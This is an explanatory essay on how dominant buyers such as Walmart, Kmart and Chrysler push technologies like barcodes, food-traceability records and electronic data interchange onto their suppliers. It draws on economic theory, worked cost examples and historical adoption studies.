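# How dominant buyers push automation down supply chains

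## Why suppliers accept what a large buyer demands

Large buyers such as retailers, carmakers and governments often require suppliers to adopt a technology or standard as a condition of doing business. Retailers have done this with barcodes, electronic ordering and radio tags, and by 2026 some buyers were writing terms about artificial intelligence into their contracts. Suppliers usually have to buy and run the new systems themselves, but they often comply, mainly because they could lose the buyer's business if they refused.

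A *dominant buyer* is a customer that accounts for so much of a supplier's sales that losing it would seriously harm the supplier. A *mandate* is a buyer's demand that suppliers adopt a technology or standard, or risk losing orders.

Since August 1, 2025, Walmart has required an electronic notice for every food delivery, a barcode on each pallet that links to the notice, and another barcode on each case, according to its *Food Traceability* page. The records help to trace contaminated food to its source. These demands can also reach firms that don't sell to Walmart directly. A firm's *tier* is its distance from the final buyer, so a company that bags lettuce and sells it to Walmart is in tier one, and the farm that grows the lettuce is in tier two. Walmart's *Food Traceability KDE Requirements*, a list of the "key data elements" for the notice, has a line for earlier steps such as harvest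 and cooling, and the bagging company has to get those records from whoever did the work. Some buyers use a *flow-down*, a contract term that a supplier must also impose on its own subcontractors. Walmart comes close to this in *Audits and Certifications*, where it expects the makers of its private brands to hold their own supply chains to "the same rigorous standards".

US law requires less of suppliers than large buyers do, and its deadline is later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a tracing rule that covers only certain high-risk foods, and in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* it proposed moving the compliance date from January 20, 2026 to July 20, 2028. Walmart's deadline came almost three years before the proposed date, and in its *Food Traceability* notice the company told suppliers that it would contact all non-compliant ones within 45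 days. Food Dive, a trade news site, reports that more than 70 retailers, wholesalers and food-service companies have set their own tracing requirements, and that nearly half of those with announced programmes want data from all their food suppliers. The count comes from Repositrak, which sells tracing software. "It's not the FDA deadline that matters," said Mark Johnson, then a partner there. Repositrak profits when suppliers hurry, but Walmart's earlier deadline supports Johnson's claim.

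### Where the buyer's power comes from

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or a firm. To call a retailer powerful means little until one adds over whom. Emerson put the idea as an equation:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

A supplier's dependence on a buyer rises with the buyer's share of its sales and falls with how easily it could find other customers. The buyer also depends on the supplier, especially when it needs what the supplier makes and can't easily get it elsewhere. The buyer's advantage is the difference between the supplier's dependence and its own. A carmaker that takes half the output of a parts firm may still have little advantage over it if nobody else can make the part.

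Emerson listed four ways the weaker side can restore the balance. A supplier can care less about the account, find other customers, make the buyer value its goods more, or join with other suppliers so that the buyer has nowhere else to go. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, which makes a demand less painful to meet but leaves the weaker side as dependent as before. One of his examples was industry's drive for more efficient plants and better technology. A supplier that automates to cope with a customer's terms remains just as dependent on that customer, who can make another demand next year.

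Finding other customers is hard. When the French retailers Carrefour and Promodès merged, the European Commission's *Affaire n° COMP/M. 1684* (2000) examined where their suppliers could sell instead. For most groups of food products in France, food retailers accounted for more than 70% of sales. Selling to restaurants and wholesalers required different pack sizes, and sometimes different machines to produce them, as well as different contacts and delivery arrangements. The Commission concluded that most suppliers could not quickly and easily replace a lost supermarket customer.

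In 1952, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described the power of large buyers over their suppliers as "countervailing power", in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). He thought that big sellers give rise to big buyers, because a buyer strong enough to resist them can take a share of their profits. A large retailer can make the product itself, or offer one supplier all its business in return for a lower price. According to Galbraith, large buyers more often keep the seller unsure of their intentions. Manufacturers plan production around a large customer's orders, so the fear of losing those orders is enough to make them give concessions.

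Size alone does not guarantee any of this. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, surveys the theories and notes that economists have no agreed model of bargaining between a few buyers and a few sellers. In many models, a big buyer does better because it can more credibly threaten to produce the good itself, or because the supplier would struggle to sell so large a quantity to anyone else. But Snyder also cites studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed with each other. Inderst's slides for the OECD, *The Economics of Buyer Power*, add that a large retailer with many products is not necessarily the stronger party. Bargaining power depends on the total loss each side can inflict on the other, and a supermarket without a famous brand of coffee may lose shoppers too.

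### The supplier's calculation

A supplier's decision comes down to a comparison. It should comply if

p × L + b > c

where p is the chance, as the supplier judges it, that the buyer will drop it for refusing; L is the yearly profit it would then lose; b is the yearly benefit that the technology brings to the supplier itself; and c is the yearly cost of complying.

Suppose a supplier has $20 million in annual sales, 30% of them to one buyer, and a profit margin of 10%. The buyer's orders are worth $6 million and earn the supplier $600,000 in profit. If compliance costs $150,000 a year and otherwise brings no benefit, the supplier will comply only when it thinks the chance of being dropped for refusing is above 25% ($150,000 / $600,000). Small changes in the supplier's situation can change that threshold a lot.

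| Change to the example | Yearly profit at stake | Chance of being dropped above which it complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | 25% |
| The technology saves the supplier $60,000 a year | $600,000 | 15% |
| The supplier could replace half the lost sales | $300,000 | 50% |
| The buyer takes 10% of sales, not 30% | $200,000 | 75% |
| The buyer takes 5% of sales | $100,000 | It never complies |

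The 10% margin probably understates what the supplier would lose. It would still have to pay rent and salaries after losing the order, so its loss in the first year or two would be the revenue minus only the costs it could cut. If that comes to 25% of sales, the profit at stake is $1.5 million, and a 10% chance of being dropped is enough to justify accepting the demand.

A buyer's threat to drop suppliers that refuse its demands may work without being carried out, provided suppliers believe it. They will consider how much carrying it out would cost the buyer. If replacing a supplier would cost $200,000 and the supplier's compliance is worth much less, refusing looks fairly safe, unless the buyer wants to deter other suppliers from refusing. Some of Walmart's suppliers doubted the threat behind its 2003 demand for radio tags.

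A supplier deciding whether to comply weighs its own expense against the risk of losing the account, and leaves out the buyer's gain. Suppose a technology is worth $80,000 a year to the buyer but costs the supplier $150,000 a year. Together, the two firms are $70,000 a year worse off. The buyer still gains from demanding it because the buyer pays nothing, and the supplier complies if it thinks the chance of being dropped is above 25%. Full compliance therefore doesn't prove that a technology was worth its cost. An offer of payment would have been a better test, because the buyer would pay at most $80,000 and the supplier would want at least $150,000, so the project would not go ahead. Suppliers can also refuse a technology that is worth its cost. A supplier that sees only a 10% chance of losing the account will refuse to spend $150,000 even if the buyer would gain $400,000, and in that case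 the buyer should offer to pay.

### When the cost comes back to the buyer

The supplier could try to recover its $150,000 by raising its prices to this buyer by 2.5%. If the buyer accepted, it would be paying $150,000 for something worth $80,000 to it, and it would drop the mandate if it realized why the prices had risen. So a wasteful mandate lasts only while suppliers bear the cost or the buyer doesn't notice that it is paying.

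Galbraith gives two conditions under which suppliers can push the cost back. The first is that they have little profit to spare. He argued that a buyer can take only what suppliers have to give, so the tactic works on firms with comfortable profits. If a supplier's owners need a margin of at least 10% to stay in the business, and compliance cuts the margin on sales to this buyer to 7.5%, they will eventually put their money elsewhere. The buyer must then pay more or have fewer suppliers. That may take years, especially if the expense is a one-off equipment purchase rather than a cost on every case shipped. The second condition is strong demand. A supplier with more orders than it can fill has no reason to give way to any particular customer, and it has less profit at stake because it can sell the same goods to someone else.

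If every rival supplier faces the same new cost, they can all raise prices without losing the account to each other, but a supplier that raises prices alone takes a bigger risk. *UTP and Antitrust Cases in the EU Supply Chain* (2025), a collection by AIM, the European brand manufacturers' association, includes a case about a coffee supplier that announced price changes to Dagab, a Swedish grocery buyer. The two sides negotiated, and Dagab stopped buying the products. The Swedish competition authority did not regard this as retaliation and closed the case in October 2024.

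The supplier may also try to recover the money by charging its smaller customers more, which economists call the waterbed effect. Galbraith expected roughly the opposite, that suppliers would have to give smaller buyers part of the concessions they had made to large ones.

### How a mandate can break a deadlock

So far b, the supplier's own benefit, has been fixed, but for many technologies it depends on how many other firms use them. A *network effect* is each user's gain from a technology when more firms adopt it, as with the telephone. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished this direct effect from an indirect one. For example, when more people buy a computer, programmers write more software for it, which benefits its owners.

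In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay what a product would be worth to them with no other users, plus the extra value of its network. Each new user adds to that extra value, but adds less than the last. Customers have to decide before they know how large the network will be, so they act on what they expect. Katz and Shapiro showed that the same costs and tastes can then lead to several different outcomes, each confirming the expectations that produced it. If customers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

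Suppliers can also all put off adopting a technology because each expects the others to. Suppose 100 suppliers could adopt a common data format at a cost of $10,000 a year each, and each user gains $300 a year for every other user, because software and trained staff become cheaper. A firm that adopts alone loses $10,000. If all of them adopt, each gains 99 × $300, or $19,700 after costs. Adoption pays once 34 others have joined, but nobody wants to be among the first. Store owners and manufacturers had a similar reason to wait for each other over barcodes, since scanners and coded goods are of little use without each other.

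Suppose a dominant buyer imposes the format on 40 of the 100 suppliers. Each of the 40 then has 39 fellow users, which makes the format worth $11,700 to it. That exceeds the $10,000 cost, so all 40 would keep the format even if the buyer withdrew its threat. Joining would be worth $12,000 to a newcomer, so the other 60 join by choice. If the buyer had imposed the format on only 20 suppliers, each would gain just $5,700. Those 20 would use the format only as long as they feared the buyer, and no other suppliers would join. Whether firms keep using a technology after the pressure ends is therefore better evidence of its value than whether they use it under pressure.

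Economists disagree about how often such deadlocks happen. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry of firms with identical preferences and complete information does not get stuck on an inferior standard, but it can when firms are unsure about one another. A public mandate reduces that uncertainty because each supplier knows that the others have received the same order. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that firms can settle many network effects through ownership and contract, without market failure. This is only a weak objection to mandates, because a purchase contract is one way to settle those effects.

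A supplier can also lose the benefit when it has several large buyers. Katz and Shapiro pointed out that the relevant network is the set of products that work together, and that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility even when it would benefit society. According to Food Dive, most retailers and wholesalers treat the federal food-tracing rule as a baseline and add their own requirements. A supplier with five large customers may therefore end up running five versions of the same system.

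### Does buyer power discourage investment?

With a mandate, a large buyer can force a supplier to make one particular investment. The buyer's power also affects the other investments the supplier might make by choice, and economists have reached opposite conclusions about how.

The pessimistic argument rests on the hold-up problem, in which a buyer can bargain away the return on money that a supplier has already spent and cannot recover. *Buyer power and quality improvements* (Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo, 2007) models one producer and two retailers. The producer first pays to improve its product, then the retailers make take-it-or-leave-it offers. In equilibrium, each retailer gets what it adds to total profit, and the producer keeps the rest. Suppose total profit is 100 with both retailers and 70 with only one. Each retailer adds 30, so the producer keeps 40. If shoppers come to see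 the retailers as less alike, so that total profit with only one would be 55, each adds 45 and the producer keeps 10. An improvement that raises all profits by a fifth is then worth 2 to the producer instead of 8, so the producer no longer makes it if it costs 5. The retailers themselves can lose if their larger share does not make up for the smaller total profit.

Inderst and Wey (2010), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, reply that a large buyer can make a supplier more willing to invest even while reducing its total profit, because the decision depends on the extra profit the investment brings. In their model, the supplier can spend money to lower its production costs, and a large buyer can threaten to make the input itself because it can spread the fixed cost over many outlets. Suppose the supplier and a smaller buyer share a profit of 100 equally. An investment that raises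 the profit to 120 brings the supplier 10. A large buyer with an alternative worth 65 will insist on 65, which leaves the supplier only 35. But the buyer's 65 does not grow when the supplier invests, so the supplier keeps the whole extra 20. If the investment costs 15, the supplier makes it only when it faces the large buyer. The supplier may gain even more than 20, because lower costs also let it supply the buyer's competitors more cheaply, which makes it less attractive for the buyer to produce the input itself and so reduces the 65.

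These results can both be right because they start from different sources of power. Battigalli and colleagues vary how replaceable the retailers are, while Inderst and Wey vary how large they are. In an earlier model in *Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (2007), Inderst and Wey showed that large buyers can also lead suppliers with limited capacity or rising costs to increase output. Chen's *Supplier Innovation in the Presence of Buyer Power* (2019) found that stronger buyers bring more variety and higher quality as long as demand is not too sensitive to price. Chen's working paper of the same title had found that the effect could be negative, positive or zero, depending on the kind of innovation and the source of the buyer's power.

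Both of the opposing models also assume that the contract cannot specify the investment. A mandate specifies it, so neither model directly predicts whether suppliers will install the scanner or the software. The hold-up problem still applies afterwards, when the supplier has paid for equipment that suits one customer and that customer asks for a lower price.

Suppliers with powerful buyers appear to invest less in research and development (R&D). Köhler and Rammer's *Buyer power and suppliers' incentives to innovate* used 1,129 observations of German firms and found that such suppliers were less likely to invest in R&D, though the effect was weaker where the buyers faced strong price competition. Köhler's *Bargaining in Vertical Relationships and Suppliers' R&D Profitability* (2014), which covered 472 German manufacturers, estimated that an extra percentage point of R&D intensity cut profits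 two years later by about 14% for a supplier wholly dependent on its three largest buyers, but raised them by 10% for a monopolist. In China, *Customer Concentration, Firm R&D Investment and Moderation Effects* by Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) found less R&D at listed firms that relied heavily on major customers.

Other Chinese studies complicate this. *Concentrate or Diversify?* (2025) found that manufacturers' green innovation first rose and then fell as they came to depend on fewer customers. *Too Few to Fail?*, which followed listed firms from 2015 to 2022, found that digital innovation simply rose, and attributes this to better supply-chain management and more transparent information. All of these findings are correlations, and firms with a few big customers differ from other firms in many ways. One possible explanation is that suppliers with large customers put more effort into the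 systems that connect the two, and less into research that might have won them other customers.

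## Barcodes on groceries and general merchandise

The Universal Product Code (UPC), the numbering system behind the barcodes on US retail goods, began in the early 1970s as an agreement between grocers and their suppliers. About a decade later Kmart, and then Walmart, required clothing suppliers to use barcodes. The technology had therefore spread without a mandate before these buyers imposed one. Surviving records show which manufacturers signed up and when.

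### How the grocery industry agreed on a code

Around 1970, American grocers earned less than a penny after tax on each dollar of sales, and checkout clerks were a significant part of their costs (Gerena, 2014, *Reading Between the Lines*). Staff also stuck a price on every item and had to replace the stickers whenever prices rose. A scanner could look up prices in a computer instead, but it needed a number on each product. Manufacturers and store chains all had their own numbering systems.

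Trade associations tried and failed to agree on a common product number in the 1960s. Manufacturers wanted ten digits, five to identify the firm and five to match the item numbers they already used, because that would be cheap for them. Retailers wanted only five, which clerks could key in faster. In 1970, six associations tried again with a committee of ten senior executives from both sides of the industry, whereas earlier groups had relied on technical experts who lacked the authority to settle anything. The committee hired the consultancy McKinsey and chose the ten-digit code within seven months.

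Before the committee announced its choice in May 1971, McKinsey's consultants asked leading grocery executives to commit to the code in writing. The last confirmations arrived the night before the announcement. These written promises reduced the kind of uncertainty that causes deadlock in Farrell and Saloner's model.

The committee spent another two years choosing a symbol. It had to fit into 1.5 square inches, scan from any angle and print clearly on ordinary presses. IBM's striped design beat RCA's bull's-eye in 1973, largely because it worked better with different kinds of printing. It first appeared in a shop in June 1974, on a packet of Wrigley's gum at a supermarket in Troy, Ohio.

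### Why manufacturers joined, and what each side spent

Basker and Simcoe (2020) point out in *Upstream, Downstream* that the planners expected retailers to get most of the benefit while suppliers bore significant costs. McKinsey forecast $1.4 billion in easily measured savings, mostly for retailers. Manufacturers joined partly because they feared that, without a common standard, each large chain might require its own symbol. Barry Franz, who represented manufacturers during the code's development, recalled that they would have needed separate inventory for each chain. A shared code would cost them less than that, even if it brought no other benefit. The power of large buyers thus influenced suppliers before any of those buyers had demanded a barcode.

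A manufacturer paid a one-time registration fee of between a couple of hundred dollars and just over $10,000, depending on its revenue, and received enough numbers for 100,000 products. It also had to make room for the symbol on its labels, and some firms needed more precise printing equipment to keep the bars from smearing. Adding the symbol was easier for many food companies because they already had to redesign their packaging to meet new FDA labelling rules, introduced in 1973, for foods with added nutrients or nutritional claims.

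Supermarkets had to spend much more. Basker and Simcoe cite an estimate of $300,000, in 1982 dollars, for an early scanning system in a store with several checkouts. The planners thought the barcode would pay for itself only if manufacturers put it on 75% of grocery labels and 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, installed scanners. At $300,000 each, those 8,000 systems would have cost $2.4 billion.

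Manufacturers adopted barcodes before most stores did, and for years they paid for labels that few stores could read. By mid-1975, half the items in a supermarket, by volume, carried the symbol, but only thirty stores were scanning them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered, but there were only 78 scanner installations, about 1% of the planners' target. *Business Week* wrote about "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed", according to Stephen Brown's 2001 history of the barcode. By 1980, more than 90% of grocery products had barcodes. Stores did not pass 8,000 installations until the early 1980s, and had about 10,000 by 1984.

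Retailers had good reasons to delay adopting scanners. Unions, which feared job losses, and consumer groups, which feared wrong prices, campaigned together for laws requiring supermarkets with scanners to keep a price sticker on every item. Six states had such laws by 1976, which removed one of the main savings from scanning. Borrowing was also expensive, and early scanners had trouble with wet or crinkled packages.

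Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, concluded that the early gains from scanners were small relative to their fixed costs. The study matched records of scanner installations to census data on individual stores from 1972, 1977 and 1982. Scanners raised a store's labour productivity by about 4.5% on average in the first few years, and by more in stores that sold more packaged goods. If a supermarket had a payroll of $1 million, a 4.5% rise in productivity would let it do the same work for about $43,000 less a year, so a $300,000 system would take seven years to pay for itself, even without interest.

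Later gains were far bigger. Brown cites a 1999 Price Waterhouse Coopers estimate that the UPC was saving the grocery industry $17 billion a year. Brown worked for the Uniform Code Council, which ran the system, so had an interest in its success, but still thought that retailers had gained more than manufacturers. Retailers saved labour, learned exactly what was selling, and sold that information to their suppliers. Brown thought consumers gained most of all, and Basker's later research, which Gerena quotes, found that grocery prices fell considerably in the first decade of scanning.

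### Kmart and Walmart make it a condition

General merchandisers started using barcodes to keep track of stock. In 1981, Kmart gave staff hand-held wands to scan goods on the sales floor and in the stockroom, so they could replace what had sold. Each of Walmart's annual reports from 1982 to 1986 mentions spending on scanning systems. Both companies later required clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item, Kmart from 1983 and Walmart from 1987.

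A shirt maker in 1983 had more reason to adopt barcodes than a soup company in 1974, because Kmart already had scanners and the same code would work at any other store that scanned. Registration was also cheap compared with the value of the Kmart account. If a firm sold $2 million of clothes a year, 30% of them to Kmart, at a 10% profit margin, losing the account would cost it $60,000 a year in profit. If barcodes cost $6,000 a year, the firm should have complied as long as it saw at least a 10% chance of losing the account. Kmart staff could check compliance by trying to scan the shirts, so the company didn't need inspectors or certificates.

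The barcode had begun to spread beyond food before Kmart required it in 1983. Food and drink companies made nearly two-thirds of registrations up to 1975, but only a minority of new ones by 1982. Some of the non-food companies may have expected the requirement, and others sold products like shampoo to supermarkets. New registrations clustered in 1983, and Gerena writes that they spread "like wildfire" once Kmart and Walmart made their demands. The mandates probably sped up a spread that was already under way. By 1992 there had been close to 100,000 registrations, although the code's developers had expected fewer than 10,000 companies ever to use it.

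### How registration spread among manufacturers

In a 2021 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Basker and Simcoe linked the registration files to US census records on about 779,300 manufacturers from 1975 to 1992. They could match only 40% to 50% of registrations to a business, and they matched larger firms more often. They could see when a firm registered, but not whether it later printed barcodes on its products.

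They wanted to know whether manufacturers were more likely to register when more of their customers had scanners, which would be a network effect between the two sides. But they had no data on scanners outside the grocery trade. They reasoned that stores buy scanners when many of the goods they sell have barcodes, so they measured how many other manufacturers selling through the same kinds of store had registered. For a fruit canner, these include makers of salad dressing and tobacco, and magazine publishers, because they all sell to grocers. The measure leaves out other fruit canners:

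adoption by others = Σᵣ sᵣ × (Σₘ uᵣₘ × aₘ)

Here r is a type of store and m is a manufacturing industry other than canning. sᵣ is the share of the canning industry's sales that goes through store type r, uᵣₘ is the share of that store type's revenue that comes from industry m, and aₘ is the share of industry m's workers employed by registered firms. Suppose canners sell 80% of their goods through grocers and 20% through department stores, and the sum in brackets is 50% for grocers and 10% for department stores. Adoption by others is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

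In an average year, 0.34% of unregistered manufacturers registered. When adoption by others was 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the rate was about double, at 0.67%. Barcodes may have been cheaper or more useful in some industries, so Basker and Simcoe also compared each industry with itself over time. The estimate fell by about 30% but remained clearly positive. Adoption by nearby manufacturers made almost no difference, which suggests that firms weren't just copying their neighbours.

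These results fit a network effect, but mandates could produce the same pattern. If Kmart tells all its clothing suppliers to use barcodes, shirt makers and shoe makers will register at about the same time, whether or not either benefits from the other's decision. Basker and Simcoe had no records of who supplied whom, so they could not separate firms that registered because a retailer required it from firms that saw an opportunity. Food companies' early registrations are better evidence that suppliers will adopt a standard without a mandate, since most came before any large retailer is known to have demanded barcodes.

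### What happened to manufacturers that registered

Basker and Simcoe tested whether registration helped firms by comparing how firms changed after registering with how firms that had not registered by 1992 changed. They first used all the unregistered firms for comparison, then paired each registering firm with one unregistered firm of similar age, size and recent growth. They allowed pairs from different industries because firms in the same industry, such as two shirt makers, face the same retailers. If only one of them registers, the reason probably lies in the firm itself, and it may then take orders from the other.

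| Change after registration | Compared with all unregistered firms | Compared with matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +16% | +13% |
| Revenue | +20% | +10% |
| Yearly chance of applying for a new trademark | +4.4 percentage points | +4.5 percentage points |

Basker and Simcoe use trademarks as a sign of new products. Ten years after registering for barcodes, a manufacturer's yearly chance of applying for a trademark was 13 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a large increase, because only 1.6% of manufacturers applied for one in a typical year. Barcodes made it cheaper for stores to keep track of many different items, so manufacturers had more reason to offer new flavours and sizes.

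Selection may account for much of the growth in employment. Firms about to register were already growing faster than others, which is why they were matched with similar firms. The registering firms and their matches had almost identical employment trends over the five years before registration. Employment at the registering firms then rose by about 10% in the year they registered, and by another 10% over the next two years.

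The jobs appeared so quickly and in such numbers that large orders are a more likely cause than barcodes. A big order from Kmart, for example, could lead a shirt maker both to register for a barcode, because Kmart requires it, and to hire people to make the shirts. Basker and Simcoe think it "equally likely" that rising demand led firms to register as that registration brought in the orders. Matching can't solve this problem, because last year's growth doesn't reflect an order that arrives this year.

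Basker and Simcoe also ran a placebo test, treating unregistered firms from the same broad industries, with similar size and past growth, as if they had registered. Employment at those firms did not jump. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from an industry-wide boom or from the habits of fast-growing firms in general, but a new order for a particular firm could still explain it. They conclude that manufacturers needed the code to grow by supplying large retailers. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that the code made them grow, so a firm that registered without a large customer waiting should not have expected 13% more staff.

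Some of the growth also came from orders that other manufacturers lost. If Kmart moves an order from a firm without barcodes to one with them, the second firm grows and the first shrinks, and total employment may not change. Basker and Simcoe call this business diversion. They found no sign that registration made manufacturers more productive, so suppliers seem to have gained mainly from larger orders. The gains were greater when more of the other manufacturers selling through the same stores had registered. A one-standard-deviation increase in those manufacturers' adoption raised the estimated effect of registration on employment from 10% to 12% and on revenue from 7% to 10%.

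Retailers may have used the new systems to replace some of the suppliers that had helped pay for them. In industries where registration rose by 12.5 percentage points, imports rose by 6% to 7%. Scanners and computerized stock control may have made it easier for large chains to handle more suppliers, including foreign ones. Basker and Simcoe are cautious about this result. The industries where barcodes were most useful probably adopted them first, and growing imports may have encouraged retailers to buy the technology.

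### The move to two-dimensional codes

Retailers and manufacturers are now preparing to change the barcode from stripes to a two-dimensional (2D) code, such as a QR code. A striped barcode holds little more than a product number. A 2D code can also hold a batch number and an expiry date, so a checkout could block the sale of recalled or expired food. Shoppers can scan the same code with their phones to look up ingredients or recipes.

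GS1, the organization that manages barcode standards, is coordinating the change. In a joint statement published by GS1 (2024), large companies called for manufacturers to put QR codes on their packaging and for retailers around the world to be able to scan them by the end of 2027. A position paper by GS1 (2026) sets a lower minimum for checkouts, which only have to get the product number from either kind of code and can ignore other data, such as the expiry date. Until all stores are ready, products from independent brands are supposed to carry both codes.

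It is less clear how many retailers want this. Melanie Nuce-Hilton of GS1 US says in KSL's *The barcode is changing* (2026) that the industry asked for a new system about ten years ago. Dave Davis, head of the Utah Retail Merchants Association, told KSL that retailers were not "pounding the table" for it, and they have to pay for new scanners, software and procedures.

The standard is voluntary, as the UPC was, but at least one retailer has already announced its own requirements. "We're going to give you a minimum requirement," said Chuck Lasley, chief technology officer of the US department-store chain Dillard's, at a GS1 US event that Packaging World covered. The minimum is a product number and a serial number, preferably with a web address for the brand. The serial number goes beyond what GS1 asks retailers to read at checkout. If other chains set different minimums, suppliers could face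 some of the fragmentation that manufacturers hoped to avoid in the 1970s.

By late 2026, adoption was uneven. In April, four of the leading scanner makers backed the 2027 goal, according to GS1 New Zealand's *Leading scanning solution providers support GS1 global transition to next generation barcodes* (2026). Mitchell's *GS1 Australia urges retailers to upgrade to 2D barcodes* (2026) reports that in June, GS1's Australian branch was still urging businesses to upgrade their checkouts. A new scanner may not be enough, because the checkout software also has to be able to process the code. Nordqvist's *Retailers prepare to scan 2D barcodes at checkout under GS1’s 2027 goal* (2026) recommends that stores test products that carry both codes to make sure customers pay for them only once.

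Retailers can move faster with their own brands because they control both the packaging and the checkout. In July 2026, Retail Times' *Retail barcode revolution moves into next phase* reported that Tesco had recently become the first UK supermarket to switch a whole product range, its own-label sausages, to the new QR codes.

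## Electronic ordering between large buyers and their suppliers

*Electronic data interchange* (EDI) is the exchange of orders, shipping notices and invoices between firms' computers in a fixed format. US transport companies began using it in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it had spread to carmakers, retailers, healthcare and government (Kurokawa and Manabe, 2002, *Determinants of EDI (Electronic Data Interchange) Adoption and Integration*). Pressure from big customers seems to have mattered much more for EDI than for grocery barcodes, especially in the car industry.

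### What the messages replace

| Step | On paper | With EDI |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The buyer posts a printed order, and a clerk at the supplier types it in. | The buyer's computer sends an order (message 850), and the supplier's computer confirms receipt (997). |
| Delivery | The supplier packs a list with the goods, and warehouse staff count them and type in the result. | The supplier sends a shipping notice (856) before the truck arrives, and warehouse staff scan the labels on the cartons. |
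| Payment | The supplier posts an invoice, and a clerk compares it with the order and the delivery record. | The supplier sends an invoice (810), and the buyer's computer makes the comparison. |

The numbers identify message types in X12, the American standard, which had 161 of them by December 1992 (Hart and Saunders, 1993, *Themes of Power and Trust in EDI Relationships*). The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys food for US military dining halls, hospitals and ships, follows much the same steps. Under DLA's *STORES and EDI Requirements*, the customer checks the delivery and sends an electronic receipt. The agency's finance system compares the receipt with the invoice and pays every line that matches. Staff have to check the remaining lines before the agency pays them.

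A supplier's savings depend on what it does with a message after receiving it. *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter, 1995) distinguishes between adopting EDI and integrating it. A supplier can adopt it by receiving orders on a separate personal computer, printing them and typing them into its usual system. In the early 1990s this could cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Integration connects the messages directly to the supplier's own order, billing and payment systems, and could cost more than $10,000. Iacovou and colleagues thought the cheaper version was no more useful than a fax machine.

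Suppose a supplier gets 5,000 orders a year, and a clerk paid $15 an hour takes six minutes to type in each one. That takes 500 hours and costs $7,500 a year, and printing the electronic messages saves none of it because the clerk still has to type them in. Integration costing $10,000 would pay for itself in 16 months. A supplier with only 500 orders a year would need 13 years, so printing the messages may well make financial sense for a small firm. The buyer saves money either way, because it sends orders and receives invoices electronically whether or not the supplier's staff are still typing by hand.

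### What Chrysler saved

Some of the clearest figures for a buyer's gain come from Chrysler, which made EDI a condition of supplying its assembly plants. Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, analysed a decade of performance data from those plants. They adjusted for other factors that affect a plant's costs, including the volume and mix of production, the complexity of the parts, the model and engineering changes. After these adjustments, better information exchange with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total to over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year for the company.

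Better information is valuable partly because a plant can keep fewer parts in reserve when it knows what is on the next truck. In the early 1990s Chrysler had 1,600 outside suppliers and 14 assembly plants in North America, according to the University of Houston's *Chrysler in the 1990's*, and the plants had cut their stock of parts from five days' worth to 48 hours' worth.

Chrysler received all of the savings that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimated, about $137,500 a year for each of the 1,600 suppliers. Even if an integrated system had cost $50,000 per supplier, five times the figure that Iacovou and colleagues give, Chrysler could have bought one for every supplier with less than five months' savings. The mandate therefore probably saved more than it cost Chrysler and the suppliers combined, even if the suppliers gained nothing.

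The estimate may credit EDI with some of the benefit of just-in-time delivery, in which parts arrive shortly before the plant needs them, because Chrysler was also moving to that system. And if suppliers had to hold the stock that Chrysler no longer held, they bore part of the cost of Chrysler's savings. Case studies of German and British carmakers suggest that this kind of shift was common. Reekers and Smithson (1996), in *The role of EDI in inter-organizational coordination in the European automotive industry*, found that EDI helped both sides streamline their work, but that manufacturers still optimized their production at their suppliers' expense.

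### Why a buyer may want only some suppliers to connect

Wang and Seidmann (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange*, modelled a buyer with several competing suppliers whose costs rise as they produce more. In their model, each supplier's adoption of EDI helps the buyer and can harm the other suppliers.

Suppose a buyer needs 2,000 units and has two suppliers, A and B. For each supplier, the 900th unit costs $9 to make, the 1,000th costs $10, the 1,100th costs $11, and so on. Paperwork costs the buyer another $2 per unit unless the supplier uses electronic data interchange (EDI). The buyer splits its order so that a unit costs it the same from either supplier, including paperwork.

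| Who uses EDI | A sells | B sells | Buyer's cost per unit, with paperwork | A's profit before the cost of EDI | B's profit before the cost of EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 at $10 | 1,000 at $10 | $12 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Only A | 1,100 at $11 | 900 at $9 | $11 | $6,050 | $4,050 |
| Both | 1,000 at $10 | 1,000 at $10 | $10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

If a large buyer has two suppliers, A and B, and only A adopts electronic data interchange (EDI), the buyer pays A $2 more per unit than it pays B and still saves $2,000 overall. B loses $950 in profit even though it changed nothing. If EDI costs each supplier $800, A gains by adopting it first, and B then adopts it to win back its $950. Both end up with the same sales and prices as before, but each has spent $800. The buyer saves $4,000 without threatening either supplier. In Wang and Seidmann's full model, consumers can also gain,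 but the suppliers may gain nothing.

Now suppose B keeps its records by hand and would have to spend $6,000 on EDI. That is more than the $5,000 it earns from this buyer, so a mandate would drive it away, and the buyer would have to get all 2,000 units from A at $20 each. A subsidy large enough to persuade B would cost the buyer more than $5,000 and save it only $2,000, so the buyer does best to leave B on paper. If paperwork cost the buyer $8 per unit, however, connecting B would save it $8,000, and B would accept a subsidy of just over $2,800 because it would now lose many more sales by staying on paper. Wang and Seidmann likewise concluded that a subsidy can be better than a mandate when the buyer has a lot to gain and EDI is expensive for suppliers.

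Some buyers connect only part of their supplier base. GSA Global Supply, the supply arm of the US General Services Administration, calls EDI its preferred method but restricts it to vendors with at least 50 purchase orders a month. One argument for connecting every supplier is that a buyer has to keep its old system running until the last supplier has switched. Hart and Saunders gave this as a reason why firms that use EDI suffer when some of their partners resist it.

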